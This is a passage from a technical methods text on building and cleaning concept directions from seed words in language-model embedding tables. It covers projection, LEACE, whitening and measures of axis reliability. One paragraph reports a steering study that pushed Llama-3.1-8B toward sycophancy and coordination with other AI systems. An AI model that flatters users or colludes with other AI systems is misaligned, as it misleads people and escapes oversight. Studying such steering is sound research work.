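| "Safe" minus "dangerous", (0, −0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.48, 0.64, 0) | 97% | 0.60 |

The estimate in the fourth row has a cosine of 0.8 with true sentiment, yet projecting it out removes 80% of the direction's squared length and lowers the cosine with the concept from 0.89 to 0.80. The sentiment component changes sign, from −2 to 1.2, so the cleaned "danger" direction now leans towards pleasant words.

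Unrelated noise in the sentiment estimate does much less harm. The estimate in the third row has the same cosine with true sentiment, yet removing it improves the direction. Some sentiment remains and a little noise is added, but no danger is removed. When the estimate contains danger, the result is perpendicular to a mixture of danger and sentiment. If the original direction and the estimate both lie in the danger–sentiment plane, only one line in that plane is perpendicular to the estimate, so the result no longer depends on the original direction. The result's cosine with danger then equals the estimate's cosine with sentiment, so projecting helps only if that cosine is higher than the original direction's cosine with danger.

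Projection can make a direction worse even when there is no confound to remove. For example, (0, 4, 0, 0) points exactly along the concept, but projecting (0, −0.6, 0.8, 0) out of it lowers its cosine with the concept from 1 to 0.80.

Longer lists reduce the noise in the estimate but not the contamination. With ten words at each pole and the same noise as in the earlier danger axes, the estimate's expected cosine with sentiment is again 0.83. Projecting out the estimate would then leave about 31% of the sentiment component. With 100 words at each pole, about 4% would remain.

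Regression can remove the contamination if ratings are available. Regressing each coordinate of the six example vectors on sentiment alone gives the slopes (0, −1.3, 1, 0.6), which contain more danger than sentiment because the unpleasant words are the dangerous ones. Regressing on sentiment, danger and frequency together gives sentiment slopes of exactly (0, 0, 1, 0), because the regression then holds danger and frequency constant. In a real table, this requires ratings of both sentiment and danger for many words. The same regression also gives a danger direction, so someone with these ratings may not need a seed list.

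### Estimating frequency and part of speech

Frequency is easier to estimate than sentiment because it only requires counting words. One method regresses each coordinate of the word vectors on log frequency and uses the slopes as the direction. The logarithm is sensible because word counts span several orders of magnitude. Another method subtracts the mean vector of rare words from that of frequent words, which is simpler but ignores the words in between. The training data of most language models isn't public, so the counts usually have to come from another corpus.

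The regression should use thousands of words of all kinds, not the seeds. In the six-word example, the slopes on frequency are (0, −0.17, 0.17, 1), so the estimated frequency direction includes some danger and sentiment by chance. A straight line may also miss part of frequency's effect. Lopardo and colleagues found that vector lengths in a tied table first rose and then fell with frequency. This suggests adding the square of log frequency to the regression and removing the directions for both terms jointly.

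Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used a third method. They averaged the differences between common and uncommon synonyms in the unembedding matrix of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. These differences aligned with their shared direction better than differences between random word pairs did, so frequency seems to have a direction there. Comparing synonyms is better than comparing unrelated words because it holds the topic constant. But one of the pairs is "bad" and "terrible", which differ in strength as well as frequency, so removing a direction built from such pairs could also remove some intensity from a danger direction.

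Part of speech can be removed by averaging the vectors of each class, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and projecting out the differences between these averages. The best words to average are those that belong to only one class. For a list that mixes "danger" with "dangerous", it is enough to remove the noun–adjective difference. With k classes there are at most k − 1 independent differences, which have to be projected out together using the joint formula.

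There is good evidence that part of speech is a strong linear property of language models' hidden states. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces least-squares concept erasure, removed the linear information about part of speech from the input to every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Steering with a direction that contains a part-of-speech component may therefore affect grammar. The experiment doesn't show how strong that component is in the embedding table.

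### Matching the seed lists beforehand

The alternative to projecting is to match the seed lists on sentiment, frequency and part of speech, so that these confounds cancel in the subtraction. This doesn't require knowing their directions in the embedding space.

Matching is the better choice for part of speech, since it is easy to use only adjectives. It is also better for frequency in most cases, because it needs only word counts. If the effect of frequency is nonlinear, the lists should have a similar spread of frequencies as well as a similar average. Regression is useful when tokenisation or a shortage of antonyms makes matching impossible.

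Sentiment is difficult to match by discarding words, because only risky–secure is left in the example. That pair gives a cosine of 1 without noise, but real vectors have noise. If the noise in each word is three times as long as its average danger part, the expected cosine is 0.43 for the single pair, 0.60 for all three pairs with sentiment left in, and 0.63 for all three with the exact sentiment axis projected out. Discarding seeds to remove a moderate confound therefore isn't worthwhile when the noise is this large.

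Adding words avoids that loss. One could add unpleasant words for safety, such as "dull", and pleasant words for danger, such as "thrilling" and "daring". But there are few pleasant words for danger, and they bring in excitement, much as words like "dull" bring in boredom. A reasonable compromise is to match sentiment as far as natural words allow, and to project out the rest only if the resulting direction still has a clearly nonzero cosine with a separate sentiment axis. There seems to be no published comparison of matching and projection for seed words, so this advice is based on the arithmetic.

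### Reporting what the projection removed

For one nuisance direction, the share of squared length removed is the squared cosine between d and n. In general it is

1 − ‖d′‖² / ‖d‖²

and it belongs next to every cleaned direction. For comparison, removing k random directions from a table with D dimensions takes away an average share of k/D. In Gemma-3-1B, with 1,152 dimensions, the 17 differences between 18 parts of speech would account for about 1.5% by chance.

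Removing a large share of d is a warning sign for two reasons. The confound estimate may have contained the concept, and even if it didn't, noise now makes up more of what remains. Suppose that (0, 4, −2, 0) also contains noise with squared length 4, at a right angle to everything else. Noise makes up 17% of the squared length before the contaminated projection and 50% afterwards, so other seed words would probably give a noticeably different result.

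Comparing the direction with a second sentiment axis, before and after the projection, is a better check than the share removed or the cosine with n. The second axis should be built from words that weren't used for the first and that concern other subjects, such as food or weather. It would reveal the change of sign in the fourth row of the table, where the cosine with true sentiment goes from −0.45 to 0.60. A small share doesn't prove that the projection worked, since the direction in the fifth row loses only 3% but ends up with more sentiment than it started with. The cosine between the cleaned direction and n is no evidence either, because the formula makes it zero.

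### When sentiment is part of the concept

Whether to remove sentiment depends on what the direction is for. With sentiment left in, the direction (0, 4, −2, 0) gives "risky" a score of 4, while "ugly", with no danger and a sentiment of −3, would get 6. This is a serious fault if the measure should distinguish dangerous things from merely unpleasant ones, but it matters less if all the words being compared are equally unpleasant.

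However, people judge dangerous things to be bad. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the projections of words onto many antonym axes in language models' embedding matrices effectively reduce to three dimensions, much as human ratings do. In psychological studies, the largest of these dimensions is usually evaluation, which runs from good to bad. If evaluation makes up much of most adjective axes, removing it may leave a short vector that is hard to estimate. Agreement with human ratings of danger could then fall even if the projection is exact, because those ratings also reflect sentiment.

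Subtracting t(d · n)n, with t between 0 and 1, removes only part of the sentiment. Half removal gives (0, 4, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.97. But unless there is a reason to choose a particular t in advance, t is another setting that one can tune until the result looks right. Reporting results with and without sentiment is more informative, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on removing it.

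### Associations that survive projection

A direction at a right angle to the sentiment axis can still produce scores that correlate with sentiment. The true concept axis, (0, 1, 0, 0), has no sentiment component, but its scores for the six example words have a correlation of −0.78 with the sentiment coordinate. Projection changes the angle between two directions, but the scores can still correlate because most words for dangerous things are unpleasant.

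Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information can remain in static embeddings after the gender direction is projected out. They took the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had treated this way and selected the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the projection. When an algorithm clustered these 1,000 words into two groups, the groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the projection. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words. It predicted the gender lean of the other 4,000 with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before.

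They explain that removing one direction leaves most similarities between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". This is a serious objection to claims that projection removes bias from a whole vocabulary. It matters less for someone who wants a single danger direction, because only that direction needs to be free of sentiment. But it also means that one axis may not capture all of a property such as sentiment, so a danger direction that has zero cosine with the axis can still give scores that depend on the property.

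*LEACE* addresses part of this problem by proving that no linear classifier can predict a class better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean vector. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and the class labels. For a property with two classes, it is enough to remove the difference between the class means, which takes at most one direction in whitened coordinates, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). Gonen and Goldberg's results don't contradict the theorem, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a direction built from ten word pairs, not the difference between the class means, and the classifier wasn't linear. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data is intractable. Even when the means are equal, a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of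 the other more often than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes.

LEACE also corrects the vectors differently from plain projection. For one property, let σ be the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the property, which for two classes points along the difference of their means. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the vectors and μ for their mean, LEACE replaces x with

x − σ · (σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

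Plain projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of σ. Plain projection sets the multiple by the vector's dot product with σ, so if σ contains danger, a word's danger affects the multiple as if it were sentiment. LEACE sets the multiple by the best linear prediction of the property from the whole vector.

Suppose the property is the sentiment coordinate and σ points along (0, −0.6, 0.8, 0), because unpleasant words in the vocabulary tend to name dangerous things. Both methods start from the same contaminated estimate, (0, 4, −2, 0). Plain projection adds 4 times the σ vector and overshoots, giving (0, 1.6, 1.2, 0). LEACE adds only 2.5 times the vector, which brings sentiment to exactly zero and gives (0, 2.5, 0, 0). The cosine with the concept is 1 for LEACE and 0.80 for plain projection. However, LEACE needs sentiment labels for many words and a good estimate of Σ, which is a large matrix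 for a language model.

The overshoot can be useful. Under the same assumptions, scores along (0, 1.6, 1.2, 0) have zero covariance with sentiment across the vocabulary, while scores along the pure danger axis covary with it. So (0, 1.6, 1.2, 0) is better for measuring danger beyond what a word's unpleasantness predicts, but the pure danger axis is better for steering, where the aim is to add danger and nothing else.

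*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is the same as LEACE if the vectors have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Under these conditions, which embedding tables rarely meet, plain projection is also the smallest edit that achieves zero covariance.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes another method, SPLINCE, which removes one property while preserving the vectors' covariance with a second label. With ratings for both sentiment and danger, it could remove sentiment while keeping the covariance with danger. This seems well suited to overlapping concepts, but the danger it preserves would include any sentiment in the danger ratings.

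### Removing the top components of the vocabulary

All the methods so far require someone to specify the confound. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) proposed a method for static embeddings that doesn't. It subtracts the unweighted vocabulary mean from every vector, computes the principal components of the whole vocabulary and projects out the first few. Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb is to remove one component for every 100 dimensions. They removed three from 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings and two from GloVe embeddings of the same size.

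PCA is normally used to keep the largest components, but this method removes them because they mostly describe how words are used in general, not what they mean. Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their coefficients on the first two components and found that both coefficients were visibly related to word frequency.

After this treatment, the correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings rose by an average of about 1.7 points across seven datasets and both embeddings, although one GloVe result fell from 77.0 to 74.4. Accuracy on analogies improved by only 0.4%, which the paper attributes to subtraction having already cancelled part of the dominant components. Axes between antonyms are also computed by subtraction, so the method probably helps them less than it helps single-list centroids.

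Projecting out a top component can remove part of the concept if the component contains it. In the six-word table, the leading component around the joint mean is (0, 0.58, −0.35, −0.73), a mixture of all three properties. Projecting it out of (0, 4, −2, 0) removes 46% of the squared length, reintroduces frequency and lowers the cosine with the concept from 0.89 to 0.68. The example is extreme because every word in it concerns danger, whereas few words in a real vocabulary do. Sentiment varies across far more of the vocabulary, so the top components could contain it even if the researcher wants to keep it.

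Following the rule of thumb would mean removing 11 or 12 components from Gemma-3-1B. The experiments with static embeddings don't show that this number is right for a language model, whose top components may reflect spelling, programming code or foreign scripts. Before removing a component, one can correlate its scores with log frequency and look at the words with the highest and lowest scores. If the component's cosine with the danger direction is close to zero, removing it barely changes the direction.

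### Whitening

Whitening goes further and rescales every direction so that all have equal variance across the vocabulary. This shrinks large components, such as frequency, and enlarges small ones. Park and colleagues give a theoretical reason for whitening a language model's output vectors.

The model's predictions depend on the unembedding matrix only through dot products with the final hidden state. One can stretch and shear all the unembedding vectors, apply the compensating transformation to the hidden states, and get exactly the same probabilities. Training therefore doesn't determine the ordinary cosine between two output directions, and Park and colleagues look for a better measure. They require that two concepts which can vary freely, such as male–female and English–French, should be at right angles. They then assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, one such concept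 gives no information about the other. From this they derive a family of measures and choose the simplest,

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening both vectors. They call it a causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly at right angles by this measure, with exceptions among related ones, such as verb forms and pairs of languages.

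Danger and sentiment don't fit the assumption well. They can vary separately, since a thing can be both dangerous and pleasant, but they are probably correlated across the vocabulary. Suppose their axes are at a right angle and their correlation is −0.78, as in the six words. With only these two properties, whitening would change the cosine between the axes from 0 to 0.78. Whitening separates properties that are uncorrelated in the vocabulary, but it can make correlated ones overlap.

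*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, argues that right angles after whitening are weak evidence. It repeated, with different words, a later analysis that applied the same transformation to the language model Gemma-2B. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Groups of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" were also nearly perpendicular, as were directions from an untrained matrix. Whitening pushes token vectors apart, and vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to begin with.

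The criticism is convincing against using right angles as proof of specificity, but it doesn't show that whitening is useless for an axis between poles. Subtracting sadness words from joy words still gives a direction along which the two lists differ. A practical drawback of whitening is that it enlarges the directions with the least variance, which may contain mostly noise. The theoretical argument also concerns output vectors, so it doesn't support whitening an untied input table.

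### Filtering noise with sparse autoencoders

Recent work on cleaning concept vectors mostly uses hidden states from prompts instead of embedding rows. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with contrasting prompts for concepts such as refusal and sycophancy. They pass each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They keep only the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets of prompts, then subtract one set's mean filtered state from the other's.

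They tested the result by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts per concept and counting how many more answers matched the intended behaviour. With the best number of features for each concept, filtering improved on the plain mean difference for five of six concepts, for example from 38% to 46% for coordination with other AI systems and from 16% to 26% for sycophancy. The sixth, refusal, fell from 34% to 32%. But each prompt counts for 2 percentage points, and choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results favours the filtered version. With the same setting for all six concepts, the average was 19.7% without filtering and between 19.0% and 23.3% with it, so an improvement is plausible but small.

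For seed words, the more important limitation is that the filter keeps the features that differ most between the poles, so it can discard random noise but not a confound. If danger prompts are consistently unpleasant and safe ones consistently pleasant, a feature for unpleasantness would be among the first it selects.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, start from a related weakness of word pairs, which can differ in more than the intended concept. King and queen, for example, differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng replace word pairs with contrasting prompts, divide each difference in hidden states by its length, and add up the results. They measure length either in the ordinary way or using the covariance of the embedding matrix. In this formula, the covariance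 changes only the weight of each difference, not its direction. If all the prompt pairs differ in sentiment, no set of positive weights will cancel that difference, so the method still needs matched prompts or an explicit projection.

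## Which directions are stable and agree with human ratings

One seed list can produce many directions, depending on the choice of centring, pairing, scaling and projection. Testing whether a direction is stable requires only the embedding table and the seed words. Testing whether it agrees with human ratings takes more work because someone has to collect the ratings, but agreement is better evidence than stability that the direction represents the concept.

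### Expected agreement between two lists

Suppose two people each build a danger axis from n antonym pairs, with no pairs in common. Each person scales every offset to length 1 and takes the mean. Let r be the average cosine between two different offsets, whether they come from the same list or from different lists.

The dot product of the two means is the average of n² products, each pairing an offset from one list with an offset from the other, so it equals r. The squared length of one mean is also an average of n² products. In n of them an offset multiplies itself, which gives 1, and the other n(n − 1) average r. The squared length is therefore

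(n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Both means have about this squared length, so dividing r by it gives the expected cosine between the two axes:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The expression is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict a test's reliability from the average correlation between its questions. With r = 0.17 and eight pairs, it gives 1.36/2.19, or 0.62.

| Average cosine r | 4 pairs | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
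|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The earlier estimates were 0.13 for the properties that Grand and colleagues studied and 0.56 for the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Reaching an agreement of 0.9 takes about seven pairs at r = 0.56 but 44 at r = 0.17, so a seed list long enough for gender may be much too short for danger.

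The square root of the agreement is the expected cosine between one axis and the component the offsets share. At r = 0.17, going from 10 pairs to 40 raises the agreement from 0.67 to 0.89, but this cosine only from 0.82 to 0.94. This may help explain why Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans got much the same results from 10 pairs as from 40.

The formula holds only if offsets from different lists are as similar to each other as offsets within a list. Two people may understand danger differently, one thinking of violence and the other of financial loss. If the average cosine is 0.17 within each list but only 0.10 between them, the expected agreement with eight pairs per list falls from 0.62 to 0.37. Adding more pairs can't raise it above 0.10/0.17, or about 0.59. Researchers can't detect this problem with a single list, so it helps to have a second person write one.

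### Estimating stability from a single list

Splitting the first list is the closest substitute for a second one. Eight pairs can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the split-half cosine is the cosine between the two groups' axes, averaged over those splits. It underestimates the stability of the full list because each half is shorter. If the split-half cosine is h, the formula predicts an agreement of 2h/(1 + h) between full-length lists. At r = 0.17, h is 0.45 and the corrected value is again 0.62.

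Another test leaves out one pair and compares the new axis with the original. Their cosine is high even for a useless list, because the two axes share all the other pairs. For eight unrelated offsets it would be √(7/8), or 0.94. Comparing the omitted offset with the mean of the other seven is more informative, because that mean doesn't include it.

Resampling repeatedly draws eight pairs at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recomputes the axis each time. The samples overlap, which again inflates the cosines between the axes.

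| Comparison, for a list of eight pairs | Unrelated offsets | r = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of four pairs | 0 | 0.45 |
| Full list and list without one pair | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Omitted offset and mean of the other seven | 0 | 0.32 |
| Two samples drawn with repeats | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Two separate lists of eight pairs | 0 | 0.62 |

Leaving out one pair and recomputing the direction might give a cosine of 0.97 with the original, but that is barely higher than the value for unrelated offsets. Resampling the pairs is more useful for testing conclusions than for testing directions. If "shark" scores higher than "wasp" in 98% of the samples, the ranking doesn't depend much on which pairs one uses, though a fault that runs through the whole list would still affect every sample.

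The same tests work for the centroid of a single list if one first subtracts a reference mean. Otherwise, the part shared by all word vectors makes every comparison look good.

### PairDir and the soft–hard axis

Boutyline and Johnston proposed PairDir in *Forging Better Axes* (2023). *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms*, Cultural Cartography's guide to an R package for text analysis, describes PairDir as a measure of how parallel the offsets are. This presumably means the mean cosine between different offsets, which is r in the formula above. If so, a single pair's score is the mean cosine between its offset and each of the others.

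According to a passage that the guide quotes, Boutyline and Johnston found that PairDir consistently explained axis accuracy better than other reliability measures did. This is encouraging because PairDir needs no human ratings. As of February 2025, the paper was still under revision for *Sociological Methods and Research*, according to *Andrei Boutyline Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans built a soft–hard axis from eight word pairs. Cultural Cartography recomputed the scores with word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

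| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.169 |

With an average cosine of 0.169 between pairs, two separate lists of eight such pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.62. The weakest pair, "delicate" and "dense", doesn't contribute to this agreement. The words aren't really opposites, since the opposite of "delicate" is closer to "robust" and the opposite of "dense" is closer to "sparse". Dropping the pair raises the average cosine to 0.226 and the expected agreement to 0.67, even though only seven pairs remain. Part of that gain could be luck, because removing the lowest score always raises the average.

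The three highest scores belong to three forms of the same antonym pair. Their offsets are probably similar because they all use the stems "soft" and "hard", and this similarity raises their scores. Removing softer–harder and softest–hardest gives an estimate of the effect. The average cosine among the remaining six pairs depends on the cosine between the two removed offsets, which the table doesn't show. If that cosine is between 0 and 1, the average falls to between 0.09 and 0.15, and the expected agreement to between 0.37 and 0.52. The figure of 0.62 therefore applies only if the colleague's list also contains three forms of one pair. A list with eight different adjective pairs would probably be less stable by this measure but cover the concept better.

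Words that occur in several pairs inflate PairDir in the same way. Cultural Cartography's *test anchors*, the documentation of the function that computes PairDir, has an example with four pairs, including rest–coming and stay–fast. The average score is 0.139 for these pairs but 0.275 when the function pairs each of the four first words with each of the four second words, although the resulting 16 pairs contain no new information. Two offsets that share a word have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the words are unrelated, and each of the 16 offsets shares a word with six of the other 15, so unrelated words would score about 6 · 0.5/15, or 0.20. Scores for all combinations need to be compared with this baseline, and they can't be used in the agreement formula, which assumes independent pairs.

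### Replacing a weak pair

Boutyline and Johnston used the scores to improve the list. They kept "dense", replaced "delicate" with each of the roughly 100,000 words in the vocabulary, and calculated PairDir for each pair. They then read the 100 highest-scoring words and looked for the one that best described the intended dimension as the opposite of "dense".

Boutyline and Johnston choose by meaning among the top 100 candidates, an essential step because a high score can be partly luck. If the candidate vectors pointed in random directions in 300 dimensions, the best of 100,000 would by luck score about 0.10 higher than an average one, which is a large advantage when the average for the original list is only 0.169. Choosing by meaning reduces this risk, but part of a word's score can still be due to luck even when the word makes sense. A fair measure of the improvement would compare the new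 axis with pairs that were not used in the search.

Cultural Cartography tried 100 randomly chosen words instead of the whole vocabulary. The best result was vomitous–dense, with a score of 0.057, followed by doosras–dense and lopper–dense. Even these low scores are probably too high, because the demonstration added each candidate pair to the list without removing the weak pair, delicate–dense, so two pairs contained "dense". A cosine of 0.5 between the offsets of those two pairs adds 0.06 to an average over eight comparisons. Removing the weak pair before testing its replacements avoids this.

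Replacing one word in a seed pair also can't fix a poor choice for the other. If "dense" stays in the pair, the replacement has to be both a word for softness and an opposite of "dense", so choosing a new pair may be easier.

### What parallel offsets may share

PairDir measures whether the offsets agree, but they may have something other than the concept in common. In the six-word danger example, the offset is (0, 4, −3, 0) for dangerous–safe and deadly–harmless and (0, 4, 0, 0) for risky–secure. The first two pairs each score 0.9, while risky–secure, the only pair without a sentiment difference, scores 0.8. Replacing risky–secure with another pair whose offset is (0, 4, −3, 0) would raise the average score from 0.87 to 1 but lower the cosine with the true danger axis from 0.91 to 0.80.

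If the concept accounts for 10% of each offset's squared length, a shared sentiment difference for 7%, and unrelated noise for the rest, the average cosine between offsets is 0.10 + 0.07, or 0.17. Eight pairs would give an agreement of 0.62 but a cosine of only 0.60 with the concept. Adding more pairs can't raise the cosine with the concept above √(0.10/0.17), or 0.77.

Searching for offsets parallel to the existing ones can make the sentiment confound worse. Suppose one candidate offset of length 1 has a danger component of 0.45 and no sentiment component, and another of the same length has a danger component of only 0.1 and a sentiment component of 0.6. Their average cosines with the existing offsets are 0.14 and 0.19, respectively, so the search selects the second.

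One way to check for this is to project a separately built sentiment axis out of the offsets and recompute PairDir. If the axis is accurate, the average in this example falls from 0.17 to 0.11, and the difference is the apparent agreement that came from sentiment. If the sentiment axis also partly encodes danger, projecting it out removes real agreement too.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argues that the standard analogy test confounds three properties of word vectors. One is that offsets between two broad classes, such as countries and cities, point in similar directions even when the pairs are mismatched, as in France–London. Parallel offsets may therefore reflect the general difference between countries and cities rather than a consistent offset from each country to its own capital.

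A danger axis should capture a difference between two classes of words, but they must differ in danger and not, for instance, in part of speech. If all the danger words were nouns and all the safe words adjectives, every offset would contain the same grammatical difference, and PairDir would reward it. Shuffling the partners wouldn't reveal this, because the difference would be the same in every pairing.

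Shuffling can also lower PairDir without harming the direction. With the mismatched pairs from the earlier example (dangerous–harmless, deadly–secure and risky–safe), the average falls from 0.87 to 0.29 because frequency no longer cancels within each pair, but the mean of the unscaled offsets does not change. A low PairDir is therefore a reason to inspect the pairs, but if the researcher uses the pooled difference, the only problem may be how the words are matched.

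### Testing a list with simulated documents

PairDir works only for pairs. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, the anchor reliability coefficient or relco, that also works for centroids and for combinations of concepts. Sociologists often call seed words anchors, hence the name. The paper's final version appeared in the August 2026 issue of *Sociological Methodology*.

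The reliability coefficient measures how clearly a direction separates the seed words from other words. To compute it, the method generates a series of artificial documents in which the share of seed words gradually falls. For danger, an early document might contain mostly "deadly" and "risky", and a late one mostly words such as "atlas". The method then measures each document's similarity to the direction and regresses this similarity on the document's share of seed words. The coefficient is the slope of the regression line, so a steep slope means clear separation.

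Taylor and colleagues validated the coefficient against dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowdworkers, and against social media posts annotated by experts. This validation matters because the slope is partly circular, since the seeds help define the direction and are then used to test it. For example, four word vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, each have a cosine of 0.5 with their mean, so documents made of those words would be similar to it even though the list has no topic. A slope above zero is therefore weak evidence, yet zero is the default null hypothesis in Cultural Cartography's implementation. The revised version of the article provides baselines for judging the size of the slope and for testing hypotheses.

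The function's documentation also gives a small comparison of aggregation rules. For the four pairs that include rest–coming, the coefficient was 0.213 for the paired difference and 0.208 for the pooled one. Their intervals overlap, as expected, since the two constructions give the same vector if the offsets keep their lengths, and each simulation draws its documents at random. The centroid of the first pole alone scored 0.472, but this doesn't show that it is better than the difference, because the centroid test measures whether one list stands out from unrelated words, while the direction test uses two lists with opposite signs.

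A shared confound can raise the coefficient, as it can PairDir, but researchers can counter this by choosing the words outside the list. In the six-word example, scaling the direction (0, 4, −2, 0) to length 1 and taking dot products gives the centred danger words an average projection of 2.24. Neutral outside words have a projection of 0, so the slope is 2.24. Harmless words as unpleasant as "ugly", with a sentiment of −3, have a projection of 1.34, so using them as the outside words reduces the slope to 0.89. For the true danger axis, the slope would be 2 in both cases. A large drop therefore shows that the direction depends on sentiment, and researchers don't need to estimate a sentiment axis to detect it.

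### The rule, the words or the concept

Comparisons with human ratings show how much the aggregation rule matters relative to the seeds and the concept. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compares new and existing surveys with many methods of measuring the same beliefs in static embeddings. The surveys covered seventeen dimensions of social meaning, including gender, race and potency (how strong or weak people consider a group, such as thugs or children, to be).

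On average, the embeddings matched the surveys closely, but the match was much closer for some dimensions, such as gender, than for others, such as race. Joseph and Morgan cite earlier work that found the same pattern, in which embeddings correlated with surveys at 0.65 for beliefs about gender and 0.15 for ethnicity. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans also got higher correlations for gender than for class. These gaps between concepts are larger than most differences between reasonable aggregation rules.

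One concept's axis can correlate less with human ratings than another's because its seed pairs are few and inconsistent, even if the embeddings capture both concepts equally well. Suppose one concept has ten pairs with an average cosine of 0.56 and another has five pairs with an average of 0.05. The expected cosine with the common part is 0.96 for the first axis and only 0.46 for the second. If everything else were equal, the second axis would have less than half the correlation with ratings. This may affect race, which has few clear antonym pairs.

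The choice of words matters within a single concept too. In An, Kwak and Ahn's sentiment test, replacing the word pair changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, while replacing the rule hardly changed it.

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) examines three kinds of reliability in static embeddings. Test–retest reliability is the consistency of scores when training starts from different random numbers. Internal consistency is the consistency of scores across the words being scored, such as several words on one topic. Inter-rater consistency is the agreement between scoring rules, with each rule treated as a rater. The first two were mostly high, but different scoring rules generally did not agree. The algorithm that produced the embeddings also had a large influence on reliability.

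A scoring rule combines the seeds into a direction and also converts a word's relation to that direction into a number, so two rules can disagree even if they use the same direction. The next table gives scores for the centred danger words on the direction (0, 4, −2, 0), scaled to length 1.

| Word | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| deadly | 3.58 | 0.87 |
| dangerous | 2.24 | 0.49 |
| risky | 0.89 | 0.63 |

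"Dangerous" scores higher than "risky" by dot product but lower by cosine, because its vector is longer and has a larger frequency component. The low agreement between scoring rules is a reason to report the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that means and principal components of the same offsets give different directions. High internal consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because several words can share the same confound.

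Small samples make it hard to rank the rules for building a direction. With 59 rated items, as in the survey by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.71. Two rules tested on the same items share much of this uncertainty, so the right comparison is to resample the items and recompute the difference between their correlations each time. Comparing two separate intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty about which rule is better.

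### Better inputs: contexts and ratings

If the seed words matter more than the rule for combining them, improving their vectors first makes sense. A researcher can separate a word's senses by averaging its contextual vectors from a language model over selected sentences. One method keeps the sentences in which a model that fills in missing words predicts synonyms of the seed but not its antonyms. A sentence such as "The bridge looked ___" would be a poor choice for "dangerous" because "safe" fits equally well.

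Researchers reported that axes built from contextual vectors agreed better with human judgements than axes built from static embeddings. The improvement can't be attributed to the aggregation rule alone, since the model and the input vectors changed too. The method also needs a corpus of sentences, which researchers working with an embedding table hope to avoid.

Contextual vectors may also need rescaling, because a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. Z-scoring subtracts each coordinate's mean across a reference vocabulary and divides by its standard deviation. If 767 of a vector's 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 30, that one coordinate accounts for 54% of the average squared length before z-scoring and 0.13% after. Subtracting one pole from the other removes a large constant in such a coordinate but not its variation.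 Unlike whitening, z-scoring keeps the correlations between coordinates, so it doesn't separate danger from sentiment.

Human ratings can also help construct the axis. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines seed words with human annotations to reduce the noise in both. Ratings alone are rarely enough. With 59 rated words and 1,152 coordinates, for example, infinitely many directions can reproduce the ratings exactly, and most of them would predict new words badly. The seed words help choose among them.

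A simple way to combine the two sources is to start from a seed direction d₀ and choose the d that minimises

(w₁ · d − y₁)² + (w₂ · d − y₂)² + … + λ‖d − d₀‖²

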